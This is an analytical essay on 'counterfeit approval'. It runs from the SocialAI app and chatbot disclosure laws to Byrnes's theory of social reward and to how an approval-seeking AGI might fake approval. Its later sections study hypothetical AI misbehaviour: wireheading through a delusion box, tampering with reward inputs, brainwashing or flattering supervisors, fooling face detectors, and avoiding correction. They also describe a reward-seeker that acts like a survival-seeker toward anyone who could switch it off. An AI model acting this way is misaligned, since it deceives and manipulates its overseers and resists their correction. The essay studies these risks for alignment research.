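In September 2024 the developer Michael Sayman launched SocialAI, an iPhone app that simulated a large following. It looked like Twitter, but each user was the only human on their network. Users picked the types of follower they wanted, such as fans, sceptics or trolls, and a language model replied to each post in those styles within seconds. Sayman presented it as a place where isolated people could feel heard and get feedback.

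The app openly used bots, and no other person could see the posts, so users could not hope to win esteem or impress onlookers. If they still enjoyed the replies, the pleasure must have come from a direct reaction to kind words, from imagining an audience or from what the replies contained. A user who chose fan bots had arranged her own applause, like Berlioz's artist who turns the handle of a clapping machine. But users who chose sceptics probably wanted arguments, and those who chose trolls probably wanted to be amused, so using the app doesn't prove a taste for fake approval.

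SocialAI got plenty of press coverage at its launch, and some commentators took it for satire. It did not grow into a rival to the networks it imitated. The replies may have lost their appeal because users knew they were fake, but most new social apps fail, including those with real people on them. It would be more useful to know how many users were still posting after a month, and whether those with fans stayed longer than those with critics. Companion apps such as Replika are better evidence that artificial attention can keep users who know it is artificial, although they offer a continuing relationship with one character rather than attention from a crowd.

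### What disclosure laws assume

Several governments now require chatbots to identify themselves. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. Operators must also remind users they know to be children at least every three hours. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that, for adults as well. The European Union's AI Act contains a general duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

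One purpose of these rules is to stop deception, and the label experiments show that the information matters to people. A lonely man who believes a woman is writing to him would probably feel less heard if he learned that she was software. He is entitled to know this, however it affects his mood.

The repeated reminders rest on a more doubtful assumption, that telling people what they already know will loosen their attachment. Most users of a companion app chose it because it offered an artificial companion. A notice gives them no new information, so it changes neither p nor c in the formula. Participants in Zadro and colleagues' study knew they were playing against a computer, and exclusion still hurt them.

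Reminders might still work by bringing the knowledge back to mind. The people who chose a coupon just after reading the store's leaflet gave the flattery little weight, and a well-timed notice might put a user back in that position. If so, three hours is a long interval, since a user could have hundreds of exchanges between notices. Raveendhran and Foulk's results suggest that a notice could even have the opposite effect on people who fear judgement, by reminding them that nobody is there to judge. To find out, researchers would need to randomly vary the reminders that regular users receive and follow those users for months. Most existing experiments involve a single message or conversation.

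The notices identify the author as a machine, but they also leave out how often it praises people, which is what a user most needs to know about its praise. A person with a business plan would learn more from a warning that the chatbot praises nine plans out of ten. However, Fogg and Nass's participants had that kind of warning, and the computer's praise still cheered them up.

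## How an AGI could produce approval signals for itself

A person who enjoys compliments she knows to be fake usually still needs someone, or something, to supply them. An AGI whose designers rewarded it for winning approval might supply its own, because the reward would come from a calculation inside the system about what other minds seem to feel. How it could fake approval depends on how that calculation works. Byrnes has worked out a proposal for brain-like AGI, which would learn and choose by the same broad algorithms as the human brain. Nobody has built one, and today's chatbots, which learn mainly from text, work differently.

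### From a smile to a reward

Byrnes, of the Astera Institute, describes the human version in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, reissued as a preprint in 2026). He starts with what he calls the symbol grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022). Suppose Rita makes a political remark implying that she thinks her neighbour Tom is stupid. To feel hurt, Tom needs concepts of Rita, politics and insults, all of which he learned during his life. In Byrnes's view, the learning part of the brain stores such concepts without labels, as something like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The hardwired part took shape before Tom met Rita, so nothing in it specifies which pattern stands for her contempt.

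Byrnes's solution begins with attention. Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of walking by switching on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning another member of the same species. A predictor in the learning part of the brain comes to predict this signal, so the signal also switches on when Tom merely thinks about Rita.

Next, Tom's brain has to represent what Rita feels. Another predictor has learned from his own life which patterns go with his pleasure and displeasure. When the conspecific signal comes on, his attention shifts for a fraction of a second from his own bodily feelings to Rita. He associates any feeling his brain represents at that moment with her, and the predictor passes it to the hardwired circuitry in a form the circuitry can use. The predictor also stops learning for that moment, because otherwise it would soon learn that Rita's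 pleasure doesn't bring pleasure to Tom's own body, and would stop responding to it.

The circuit doesn't detect whom Rita's feeling is about. But it responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact with Tom, turns to face him or says "hey" to him, and people who do these things are usually thinking about him. So over the years he learns to want people to feel pleasure when they think of him in particular. This shortcut should sometimes go wrong, for instance when a colleague glances up at him while smiling at a message from her daughter.

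Finally, the hardwired circuitry turns the feeling into reward. Whether Rita counts as a friend or an enemy sets the sign, and Tom's momentary arousal, which tracks how much the encounter seems to matter, sets the size. In simplified form,

reward = relationship × importance × feeling

where relationship is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If Tom's manager has an importance of 3 and Rita has an importance of 1, a smile that indicates 0.5 units of pleasure is worth 1.5 from the manager and 0.5 from Rita. Byrnes noticed something similar at home. His nine-year-old longed to impress his parents but hardly cared about the admiration of a four-year-old who idolised him.

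In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the rewards from this circuit into four kinds.

| | The other person is thinking about you | The other person is thinking about something else |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Approval Reward: you want them to feel good about you | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy |
| Enemy | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer |

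### How much of this is hypothesis

Byrnes is confident that the brain has innate detectors for other people and predictors that extend their reach. He is fairly confident in his account of how it momentarily reads another person's feelings. He considers his proposed circuit for turning those feelings into reward much more speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has found the neurons for the conspecific signal or for the setting that separates friends from enemies, and Byrnes guesses that they are somewhere in the hypothalamus.

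The animal evidence is suggestive at most. Rats will free a trapped rat, but only if they feel friendly towards it, which fits a circuit whose output depends on the relationship. Byrnes points out that a rat might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, which wouldn't require such a circuit.

In the theory, one circuit produces both compassion and the desire for admiration, so it also has to explain why some people crave admiration without being especially compassionate. Byrnes answers that people differ in which cues trigger the circuit. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly get rewards when others are thinking about her, so she will learn to seek admiration. He predicts that people with low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to care more about status relative to compassion, but he has not checked this.

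The theory may be hard to test on people's behaviour. When a reader of *Social drives 1* suggested several psychological experiments, Byrnes replied that he could usually explain either result. If people with worse stage fright looked at the audience's eyes more, he could say that eye contact causes the fear, and if they looked less, that they were avoiding eye contact. An experiment cannot support the theory if either result would fit it. Tracing the connections of the brain's face detector, which Byrnes also suggests, would be a better test, because researchers might find nothing like the conspecific signal.

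For now, the case for the circuit is that it agrees with everyday experience and with what neuroscientists know about its parts. But programmers could build the same calculation into an AGI even if human brains do something else.

### Three ingredients for a machine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers how an AGI might be given human-like social drives, though he does not want to copy human instincts wholesale. An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, and he hopes Approval Reward would add some respect for what people want. He has no finished plan and expects even his favourite version to fail.

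The AGI would first need concepts of human emotions, with labels that its reward function could use. It might have such emotions itself and learn the concepts from them, as Byrnes thinks people do. Or it might form the concepts by watching many videos of people, and programmers would then have to find and label them. Byrnes leans towards the labelling approach. However, there is no complete model of human emotions to guide the programmers, and he does not know whether the partial ones are good enough.

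The AGI would also have to apply these concepts to people. Programmers could train detectors for faces and speech with ordinary machine learning and tune them to ignore animals. They would probably also reward the AGI for paying attention to people, since people seem to have an innate drive to think about one another.

Finally, the AGI would need approval from real people. Watching videos could teach it to sympathise, but not to seek approval, because the people on the screen are not reacting to it. Byrnes imagines people talking to the AGI, giving it problems and saying "great!" when it solves them. A video classifier could pick out the people whose approval counts. He notes that this would give programmers an advantage over parents, who cannot choose whom their teenagers admire.

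With all three in place, the reward function would reward the AGI when a detector indicated that the right person was present and a labelled concept indicated that the person was pleased with the AGI. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes calls Approval Reward a non-"behaviorist" part of the reward function, meaning that the reward depends on what the agent is thinking as well as on what it does and what happens around it. So an AGI could change its reward by changing its thoughts, which people it meets, or the people themselves.

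### Imagined approval

The easiest way for Tom to get Approval Reward is to imagine his manager praising him. Byrnes thinks that people do this constantly, often without noticing, by briefly thinking about how they must look to others. He would not be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day, or about once every six seconds over 16 waking hours, though nobody has measured this. When someone important to him compliments one of his blog posts, he wants to reread it at once, and he believes this is because he pictures the other person enjoying each paragraph. The imagined reward is much weaker than the reward from real praise, but it is immediate and takes no effort.

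Byrnes also explains why brains would reward thoughts. The hardwired part of the brain can detect a large spider in view, but not one that has crawled behind the sofa. If only visible spiders caused fear, people would learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes. The brain avoids this with predictors that trigger the real reaction whenever a thought is similar enough to the original danger. For the same reason, a friend's opinion still matters to Tom when the friend is abroad. If programmers removed this feature from an AGI, it would care about people's opinions only while those people were present.

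The cue is fake here because nobody gave the compliment. The person imagined giving it may be real, like the manager, or not. Byrnes observes in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) that people also take pride in what Jesus or a cartoon character would think of them. A few even write themselves into fan fiction in which the hero compliments them.

Imagined approval can still be accurate. Tom may have done good work and correctly predict that his manager will like it, much like Smith's conscientious person, who takes comfort in how others would regard him if they knew the facts. But Tom could also make up the approval. If he imagines it coming from his manager, the manager's real reaction can eventually correct him, whereas a cartoon character has no real reaction to check against. A reader of Byrnes's essay asked how anyone could correct imagined approval once it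 had drifted away from what is actually good. An AGI's imagined approval might drift further than a person's because the AGI could imagine its admirers in more detail and for longer without getting tired.

### Disapproval that never registers

An agent can also raise its total reward by keeping real people's disapproval from registering. Suppose Tom's manager frowns at his report, indicating a feeling of −0.5. With an importance of 3, the frown lowers Tom's total reward by 1.5 units. He could avoid this loss in several ways.

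| What Tom does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the frown at face value | −1.5 |
| Decides that the manager doesn't matter much (importance 1) | −0.5 |
| Looks away and thinks about something else | 0 |
| Mistakes the frown for a smile | +1.5 |
| Decides that the manager is an enemy | +1.5 |

The last row follows from the change of sign. Once the manager is an enemy, annoying him is pleasant, so hostility is as rewarding as delusion. Byrnes lists all of these escapes and one more, looking at someone without registering them as a person. He argues that people learn these escapes rather than stumble into them. Disapproval hurts, so any train of thought that makes it stop brings relief, and the brain learns to repeat it.

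Only one of these escapes, mistaking a frown for a smile, creates a counterfeit approval signal. The others remove genuine evidence, which can mislead just as badly. If Tom's manager likes half of his reports and Tom looks away whenever he sees the start of a frown, Tom will remember only favourable reactions.

In an ordinary human parallel, someone whose friends dislike his hobby stops mentioning it to them. But people do not always avoid disapproval. Byrnes suggests that this is because anxiety draws their attention back to whatever is wrong, and because they like to think of themselves as people who would listen. An AGI might have neither the anxiety nor the self-image unless somebody built them in.

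Programmers could block some of the escapes. Byrnes thinks it would be easy to fix the relationship at +1, so that the AGI could never treat anyone as an enemy. But an AGI that had never felt spite might not recognise it in people, because in his theory people read others' feelings with predictors trained on their own feelings. He suspects programmers may have to leave a little spite in, perhaps only during training.

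### Flatterers as company

An agent that finds criticism unpleasant can also move to where there is less of it. Byrnes uses this to explain why powerful people surround themselves with flunkies. They can choose their company, and they most enjoy being around people who praise them. Their subordinates also become more eager to please, because approval from important people is especially rewarding. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but says that the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he felt an unusually strong urge to please them. A ruler may therefore end up with flatterers even if he appointed honest people.

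Some of this praise is insincere, like the applause that Burrus gave Nero while grieving. Some is sincere but misleading because of how the ruler came to hear it. Suppose 30 of his 100 advisers like a plan and 70 oppose it. If he keeps ten of the 30 and sends everyone else away, he will hear only sincere approval, even though most of his original advisers opposed the plan.

Byrnes thinks human psychology sets some limit to this. If Zoe admires Tom whatever he does, he has nothing to gain or lose when he talks to her. His arousal falls, her importance in the formula falls with it, and he looks for someone harder to impress. Byrnes gave this answer when a reader asked what stops groups of friends from admiring one another all day. It sounds true of many people, although plenty of rulers have apparently enjoyed flattery for decades.

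An AGI might not have this protection. If programmers gave each supervisor a fixed importance, to stop the AGI from deciding that a critic did not matter, they would also stop it from growing bored with a flatterer. If the classifier worked, the AGI could not add admirers to its list of supervisors. But if it had any influence over its work, it could bring its problems to the most easily pleased supervisor, or show each supervisor only the results they were likely to enjoy. If it controlled things that people needed, they would have the same reasons to flatter it as courtiers have with a king.

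### Artificial admirers

A gosling follows its mother because it learns what she looks like between 13 and 16 hours after hatching. If she is missing, it may follow a boot or a box. Byrnes infers that the innate detector that selects what the gosling learns to follow is not very specific. In nature this hardly matters, because the large moving object near the nest is almost always a goose.

People's detectors make mistakes too. Children worry about the feelings of teddy bears, and Byrnes gives the adult example of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who tried to help the language model LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Byrnes also speculates that adults in the Near East reacted to realistic statues as if they were alive until some time around 1300 to 800 BC. Mesopotamians fed and dressed their idols and took them to visit other idols.

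Byrnes discusses these errors mainly because they affect whose welfare an AGI would care about, and he worries that it would waste resources on the equivalent of teddy bears. But Approval Reward would depend on the same detectors, so anything that wrongly triggered them could also count as an admirer. An AGI might fake a mind that approves of it by generating a video of its supervisor beaming at it, or a crowd of invented people with convincing faces and voices. SocialAI's users did something similar when they asked for a following of fans. They knew the fans weren't real, and an AGI might know the same about its admirers, but this knowledge would make a difference only if the reward function took account of it.

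Better detectors would help less than one might expect, because a system could search for fakes that pass, whereas the gosling's detector never had to deal with a box designed to fool it. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts one artificial face in a million. That would be good enough for almost any ordinary purpose, because people rarely present it with a million fakes. But a system that tried ten million faces would find about ten that passed, on average, and could then reuse them indefinitely.

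It is harder to judge whether approval from other AGIs would be counterfeit. Another reader of the essay on approval-directed agents wondered what would happen if many copies of an AGI sought approval from one another instead of from people. If a copy had no opinions and only displayed the signs of admiration, its approval would be as counterfeit as a generated face. If it really held a favourable opinion, the esteem would be genuine under the definition used here, and the designers would object only that it came from AGIs instead of people. They could try to exclude machines from the classifier's list, but a copy that could produce a human face and voice might get round that too.

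### People changed into admirers

An AGI could also manipulate the people its detectors observe, without tampering with the detectors. *Notes on technical alignment* includes a debate between an imaginary optimist and pessimist, in which the pessimist warns that a superintelligent system that wanted admiration would "brainwash humans into adoring fans". It might then alter their brains so that they could feel more adulation than any human has felt.

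Strictly speaking, the smiles of brainwashed people are real approval signals, because they accurately reflect real admiration for the AGI. Only the way the admiration arose is fake. Brainwashed people would admire the AGI whether it had behaved well or badly, so their admiration, like hired applause, would be no evidence that it deserved any. Smith would say that the AGI had won praise without being praiseworthy.

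Cult leaders and dictators are the closest human parallel. They isolate their followers, control what they hear and punish doubt, and some of the resulting devotion is sincere. Milder versions are much more common, as when a man wins real admiration illegitimately by lying about having rescued a child from a river.

It is not always obvious which means are illegitimate. A pianist who teaches her neighbours to appreciate Bach before she plays for them has also changed her audience in a way that wins her more applause. One useful test is whether the method would work as well for someone who did not deserve the approval. Brainwashing the neighbours would win applause for any pianist, whereas teaching them about Bach would make a bad pianist sound worse to them.

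A reader of *6 reasons* suggested why people rarely get away with counterfeiting approval. Other people are hard to fool, so fake billionaires, for example, usually get found out and end up with less approval than they started with. People also can't edit their own minds, which makes it hard to fake their own approval of themselves. The reader wondered whether either limit would apply to an AGI. A system much more persuasive than any human would probably be caught less often, and one that could rewrite its own code might not need to fool anyone, because it could act on its reward directly. This is called wireheading, and whether an AGI would want to do it is a separate question.

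### Whether imagined praise wears out

In the simplest case, an AGI would imagine approval. Suppose it earns 1 unit of reward when a supervisor praises an hour's work, and 0.01 units for each compliment it imagines, at a rate of one per second. If the reward for each imagined compliment never shrinks, an hour of imagining earns 3,600 × 0.01 = 36 units, or 36 times as much as working.

Now suppose that each repetition is worth half as much as the one before. The total is

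0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … = 0.02

and it can never exceed this however long the AGI continues. An hour of work then earns 50 times as much as an hour of imagining. Between these extremes, the answer depends heavily on the rate of fading.

| Value of each imagined compliment, compared with the one before | Reward for an hour of imagining |
|---|---|
| 100% | 36 |
| 99.9% | 9.7 |
| 99% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.1 |
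| 50% | 0.02 |

Imagining praise and working give the AGI equal reward when imagined praise loses about 1% of its value each time. If it lost only a tenth of that, the AGI would get almost ten times as much reward from imagining praise as from working. These calculations also assume that the value never recovers. If a night's rest or a word of real praise restored it, the AGI could start again.

People's behaviour gives a rough check on the numbers. If Byrnes is right about 10,000 imagined glances a day and each gave 0.01 units, they would total 100 units, compared with 8 for a working day with praise every hour. Yet people still go to great lengths for real praise. Perhaps each glance gives far less than 0.01, or the effect fades. The two may also hardly compete, because the glances take so little time that people can still work for real praise.

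Byrnes's theory leaves open whether the reward from imagined praise would fade. He argues that people lose a desire once it stops predicting reward. For example, someone who finds a new activity thoroughly miserable and embarrassing might try it once more, but probably not ten more times. Imagined praise would not necessarily lose its appeal this way, because in his theory it produces real reward signals, which would keep confirming the desire for it. The reward would fade only if the predictor that responds to the thought learned that no actual person was pleased.

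In one of Byrnes's simplified examples, the predictor that makes people react to spiders learns only while they are paying attention to what they see. It still responds when they imagine a spider, but it doesn't learn from the experience. If approval works the same way, an hour of imagined compliments would not weaken the predictor's response to the next one. Only contact with real people could correct it, and an AGI absorbed in imaginary praise might have little of that.

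USC Dornsife reports an experiment that offers some indirect evidence from people. Psychologists repeatedly linked another person's joy to rewards for the participants. The participants came to care more about that person, and still did after the rewards stopped. A learned social reaction can evidently outlast what supported it, at least for a while. But this experiment was about empathy, and the participants had not made up the other person's joy.

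The two characters in Byrnes's debate also disagree on this point. The pessimist says that people need occasional real approval and a real chance of getting caught, and that they start behaving erratically or badly when isolated or given unchecked power. The optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. He adds that if people do need these things, the need may depend on some setting that programmers could change in an AGI.

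Choosing that setting would be difficult because of what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". If the predictors keep learning from people's reactions, imagined praise should become less rewarding when no real praise follows, but the AGI will also learn from any reaction it has manufactured, such as the smiles of people it has manipulated. If the predictors stop learning at some point, manufactured smiles can no longer retrain them, but imagined praise will stay as rewarding as it was then, and the old labels may stop fitting as the AGI's understanding of the world changes.

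Making imagined approval fade quickly would also weaken imagined disapproval, which works by the same mechanism and can discourage an AGI from lying when nobody could find out. If each repetition halved the effect of imagining its supervisor's disappointment, less than a thousandth of the original effect would remain after ten repetitions.

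## Whether an approval-driven AGI would prefer fake approval

An AGI that could surround itself with artificial admirers might not want to, just as many people believe heroin feels wonderful but don't want to try it. AI researchers call it wireheading when a system obtains reward by manipulating the reward signal or its inputs instead of achieving what its designers meant the reward to track. The term recalls 1950s experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through an electrode so persistently that they neglected food and sleep. Whether an AGI would behave like the rats depends mainly on how it chooses between plans and what its training has taught it to value.

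### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would wirehead if they could. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that lets the agent rewrite whatever reaches its senses. An approval-driven AGI with such a box could show itself a cheering crowd at any time.

An agent that seeks reward will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that p is the agent's estimate of the probability that there is a box, and that r is the average reward it would earn if there is one and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p, because the box, if it exists, delivers the full reward of 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most p × r + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn the full reward in a world without a box.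 Using the box is therefore certain to be better when

p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that averages 0.5 will use the box by the time it is 67% sure the box exists. An agent that averages 0.9 has less to gain, but it will still use the box by the time it is 91% sure.

Ring and Orseau concluded that two other agents would also use the box. An agent with a goal can make the goal appear to have been reached, and an agent rewarded for correct predictions can make everything it sees predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

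They then considered agents whose code the outside world could change or delete. Under simplified conditions, the reward-seeking agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive, because only losing its code could interrupt its reward. An AGI that faked its own approval might therefore still be dangerous to anyone able to switch it off.

These agents are mathematical ideals that no real computer could run, and Ring and Orseau offer arguments rather than full proofs for most of their claims. The reward-seeking agent also cares only about the number it receives, so it has no reason to object to a false one, but an AGI might care about other things.

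### Predicted reward and present values

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. It can change the reward function, for example by rewriting the code so that everything gets full marks. It can also give the reward function false information. A self-driving car would do this if it used a fault in its GPS receiver to make itself appear to have arrived, then stopped driving. An approval-driven AGI that created artificial admirers would also be giving its reward function false information.

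Suppose an AGI has to choose between two plans. It can create puppet admirers, which would bring a reward of 100 although no human approves of anything it has done, or it can honestly help someone, which would bring a reward of 10 and that person's real approval. An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward will create the puppets, even if it knows they are puppets, because it compares only the rewards.

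An agent can instead judge each plan by what it values now. If it values human approval, it gives honest help 10 and the puppets 0, because no human approves in the puppet plan. It can correctly predict that the puppets would bring more reward and still turn them down, as a devoted parent might refuse a drug that would make them happy to abandon their children.

This agent need not choose the puppets, but it might if its training taught it to value smiles and cheering as well as the approval behind them. Let c be the value it places on each unit of cheering, whatever the source. The puppets are then worth 100c and honest help is worth 10 + 10c, so the agent prefers the puppets if c is more than about 0.11. A weak desire for cheering can therefore outweigh a strong desire for real approval when fake cheering is so much easier to produce.

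An agent that judges plans by its present values can also resist correction. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world whose designers want the agent to collect diamonds but have mistakenly given it a reward function that rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares.

- An agent that maximises its predicted reward changes the settings so that rocks and diamonds both pay, then collects both.
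- An agent that judges plans by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks.
- An agent that uses its present reward function but plans as if its aims would never change has no reason to avoid the user. It gets the correction on its way and then collects diamonds, as the designers intended.

An AGI that had learned to value the wrong people's approval, or the wrong signs of it, could behave like the agent that avoids the user. Planning as if its aims would never change would remove the incentive to do so, but only under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption might fail if other people could inspect an AGI's reward function and use it to decide whether to cooperate.

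### When the admirers are real people

Valuing real approval would not stop an AGI from brainwashing people, because brainwashed people really do approve. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes uses AI researcher Abram Demski's distinction between the easy problem of wireheading, such as an agent editing its own scoring function, and the hard problem, in which an agent manipulates or deceives the human who does the scoring.

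A possible solution to the hard problem is to have the supervisor, as they are today, judge each plan before the AGI carries it out. The invented figures below add brainwashing as an option in the earlier choice.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Real approval it would bring | Supervisor's opinion of the plan today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create puppet admirers | 100 | 0 | −20 |
| Brainwash the supervisor | 60 | 60 | −50 |
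| Help honestly | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An AGI that maximises predicted reward creates puppets to approve of it, and one that maximises real approval brainwashes its supervisor into approving. Only an AGI that follows the supervisor's current opinion helps honestly, because a supervisor who hasn't been brainwashed doesn't want to be.

In practice, no supervisor could judge every plan an AGI considers. Byrnes points out that even a person considers several plans a second, or millions a year. The AGI would need a learned imitation of its supervisor to judge plans inside its own thinking, and the imitation might be wrong. Even an accurate imitation could not assess a plan that relied on physics the supervisor had never heard of. A reader suggested rewarding the AGI for explanations that the simulated supervisor could understand. That might expose some nonsense, but it would also reward false explanations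 that are clear and persuasive.

Byrnes thinks that pride already does something similar in people. He imagines Alex, who admires Hugh, a man who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval and is sure he could trick Hugh into thinking him honest. Hugh would be impressed if the trick worked, but as Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh knowing about it and being appalled. This puts Alex off, although Byrnes admits that other motives might outweigh his reluctance.

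### The optimist and the pessimist

Byrnes uses an imaginary debate in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* to examine how far pride can be trusted. The pessimist starts from a theory, popular among Byrnes's colleagues, that people generally act to maximise their future prestige. Neither the pessimist nor Byrnes thinks the theory explains everything, but the pessimist uses it to warn that a superintelligence would remake people into adoring fans.

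The pessimist also uses Byrnes's own honesty as evidence. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. That picture would not deter a superintelligence whose lies nobody could ever detect. The pessimist concludes that the desire for approval keeps people cooperative only when they have roughly equal power and can catch and shame one another.

The optimist replies that pride in one's own virtues is a different motive from wanting to be admired. People care how Jesus or a cartoon character would see them, but this doesn't make them want to brainwash the character, who doesn't exist.

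Suppose an AGI would gain 1 unit from a lie and lose 50 if caught. It tells the truth if the chance of getting caught is 5%, because the expected loss is 2.5, but it lies if the chance is 1%, because the expected loss is only 0.5. If lying also hurts its pride by 3 units whether or not anyone finds out, it tells the truth even when it is certain to get away with the lie.

Byrnes finds evidence of such pride in himself. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind. But he is barely troubled when he annoys people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident he's right. Someone who mainly feared disapproval should feel the opposite. Byrnes concludes that he fears failing by his own standards, especially in front of others.

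One reader doubted this, suggesting that confidence in being right may include an expectation that others will eventually agree. If so, Byrnes is still seeking approval when he annoys people, but he expects it to come later. The question is hard to settle by introspection, and Byrnes acknowledges that he is more neurotic than most people and may not be typical.

The pessimist then warns that an AGI could change people slowly. Suppose it wants everyone to feel constant bliss and also takes pride in following social norms. It might never break a norm, yet shift the norms until people accepted a life of drugged contentment. An AGI that wanted admiration could likewise make people a little easier to please each year. The optimist answers that an AGI proud of its conduct would notice this pattern and disapprove of it. The pessimist points out that human cultures have drifted without anyone noticing,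 but the optimist thinks a single AGI with foresight could do better.

Byrnes's own view falls between the two. He believes pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI's motives develop in the right way. He also rejects the pessimist's claim that the desire for a particular outcome must win in the end. An extremely weak desire would do nothing and an extremely strong one would override every other motive, so some intermediate strength should work, though nobody knows what it is.

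### Whether to keep learning from approval

The "visceral reaction updating dilemma" described earlier also affects which kind of approval an AGI would prefer. If programmers keep training the AGI on labels that record whether a supervisor was pleased, it may come to want fake approval. If they stop, it may no longer recognise real approval.

Suppose the labels come from a program that reads faces with 99% accuracy, and a new video-call filter makes every caller look cheerful. The program labels every call a success, so the AGI learns to want calls with the filter on. An inventive AGI might design such a filter itself.

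If the programmers stop the training before this happens, the filter can't mislead the AGI, but what it learned earlier may become ambiguous. It may have learned to value a pleased reply when supervisors wrote their own messages. If AI assistants later write most of these messages, the AGI can't tell from that training whether a warm reply still counts as the supervisor's approval. Byrnes thinks that thinking hard about philosophy could unsettle an AGI's concepts in the same way, even without new technology.

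He tentatively prefers to let the AGI keep learning, because people already live with this problem, and he hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cares about. One reader proposed designing the AGI to predict where a change to its values might lead and to refuse the change if it would end in, say, torture. The reader added that the AGI would also need decent initial values and some willingness to defer to people. Otherwise it might protect an arbitrary early preference, like the agent that avoids the user to keep collecting rocks.

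Pride may make this kind of self-protection less dependable. *6 reasons*, Byrnes's essay on why human intuitions clash with pessimism about AI, argues that an agent normally wants to keep its goals. For example, an agent that wants to cure cancer is more likely to succeed if it still wants to next year. But people's ideals mostly follow what their friends and idols would admire, so people often welcome changes in their values. An AGI with similar pride might be easier to correct, but it might also accept a gradual change that led it to prefer fake approval.

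### Proposed remedies

#### Choosing whose approval counts

Programmers could arrange for an AGI to seek approval only from Hugh, who values honesty, but Byrnes objects that they could not control how it would try to win him over. Whenever Hugh approves, he will express it, but honesty will not always be involved, so the AGI will most likely learn to want the expression of approval. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's immediate reaction depends on how the AGI comes across.

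Rewarding good behaviour directly could go wrong in a similar way. Byrnes argues that if someone secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, the robot would learn to want to be noticed following them.

#### Rewarding the belief that people approve

An AGI's reward could depend on whether it believes people approve, rather than on the smiles it sees. An AGI that created puppet admirers would then get no reward for them, because it would know that no human was pleased. Byrnes now thinks it is very important to base the reward on this kind of belief. Everitt and colleagues, who credit a version of the idea to the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, show that it can remove the incentive to feed the reward function false information.

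For this to work, the programmers must be able to read the AGI's beliefs accurately, or it could exploit their misreadings. The AGI must also have no incentive to change its own beliefs, which Everitt and colleagues achieve by having it evaluate future plans with its present model of the world. That model must be accurate about what matters. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of somebody who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Similarly, an AGI that mistook its puppets for people would be rewarded for the puppets' approval.

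Even a perfect version would not prevent brainwashing. An AGI that had turned its supervisors into devoted fans would correctly believe that they approved of it.

#### Building on a love of understanding

Byrnes's favourite approach begins with a desire unrelated to approval. In his example, Bob loves wine, comes to admire other wine enthusiasts, and then takes pride in being a connoisseur himself. Similarly, an AGI that hated confusion and enjoyed working things out might come to admire clear and honest thinkers, and take pride in sharing what it had discovered. Byrnes calls this a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI".

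Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent gives some reason to think a curious AGI would not prefer fake approval, because fake admirers would teach it nothing. But a curious agent would not necessarily be honest. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent eager to learn what its user wants might forcefully interrogate the user. Byrnes agrees that curiosity is not enough, since any agent with a goal benefits from understanding the world. His plan depends on curiosity turning into pride in honesty, and he is unsure how this happens even in people. He describes the plan as convoluted and expects it to fail, but he likes the alternatives even less.

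#### Limiting the appetite for reward

A reader of *Notes on technical alignment* recommended making AGIs risk-averse, so that they would prefer a modest but certain reward to a gamble on a huge one. Suppose honest help earns a certain reward of 10, while creating puppet admirers has a 60% chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing. If a reward of x is worth 1 − e^(−x/10) to the AGI, a reward of 10 is worth 0.63 and a reward of 100 is worth almost 1. The gamble is then worth about 0.60, so the AGI prefers honest help. An AGI indifferent to risk would compare 10 with an average of 60 and choose the puppets.

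Byrnes replied that flattery is also a safe way to earn a modest reward. If people might reject honest advice but will certainly welcome pleasing advice, an AGI that dislikes risk has more reason to flatter them. Risk aversion also gives no protection once the AGI is sure it can create the puppets without getting caught.

### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning also shapes today's language models, though they are not the brain-like AGIs Byrnes has in mind. Their training often relies on an automated grader that scores their work. A model whose goal is to help its users and one whose only goal is a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want.

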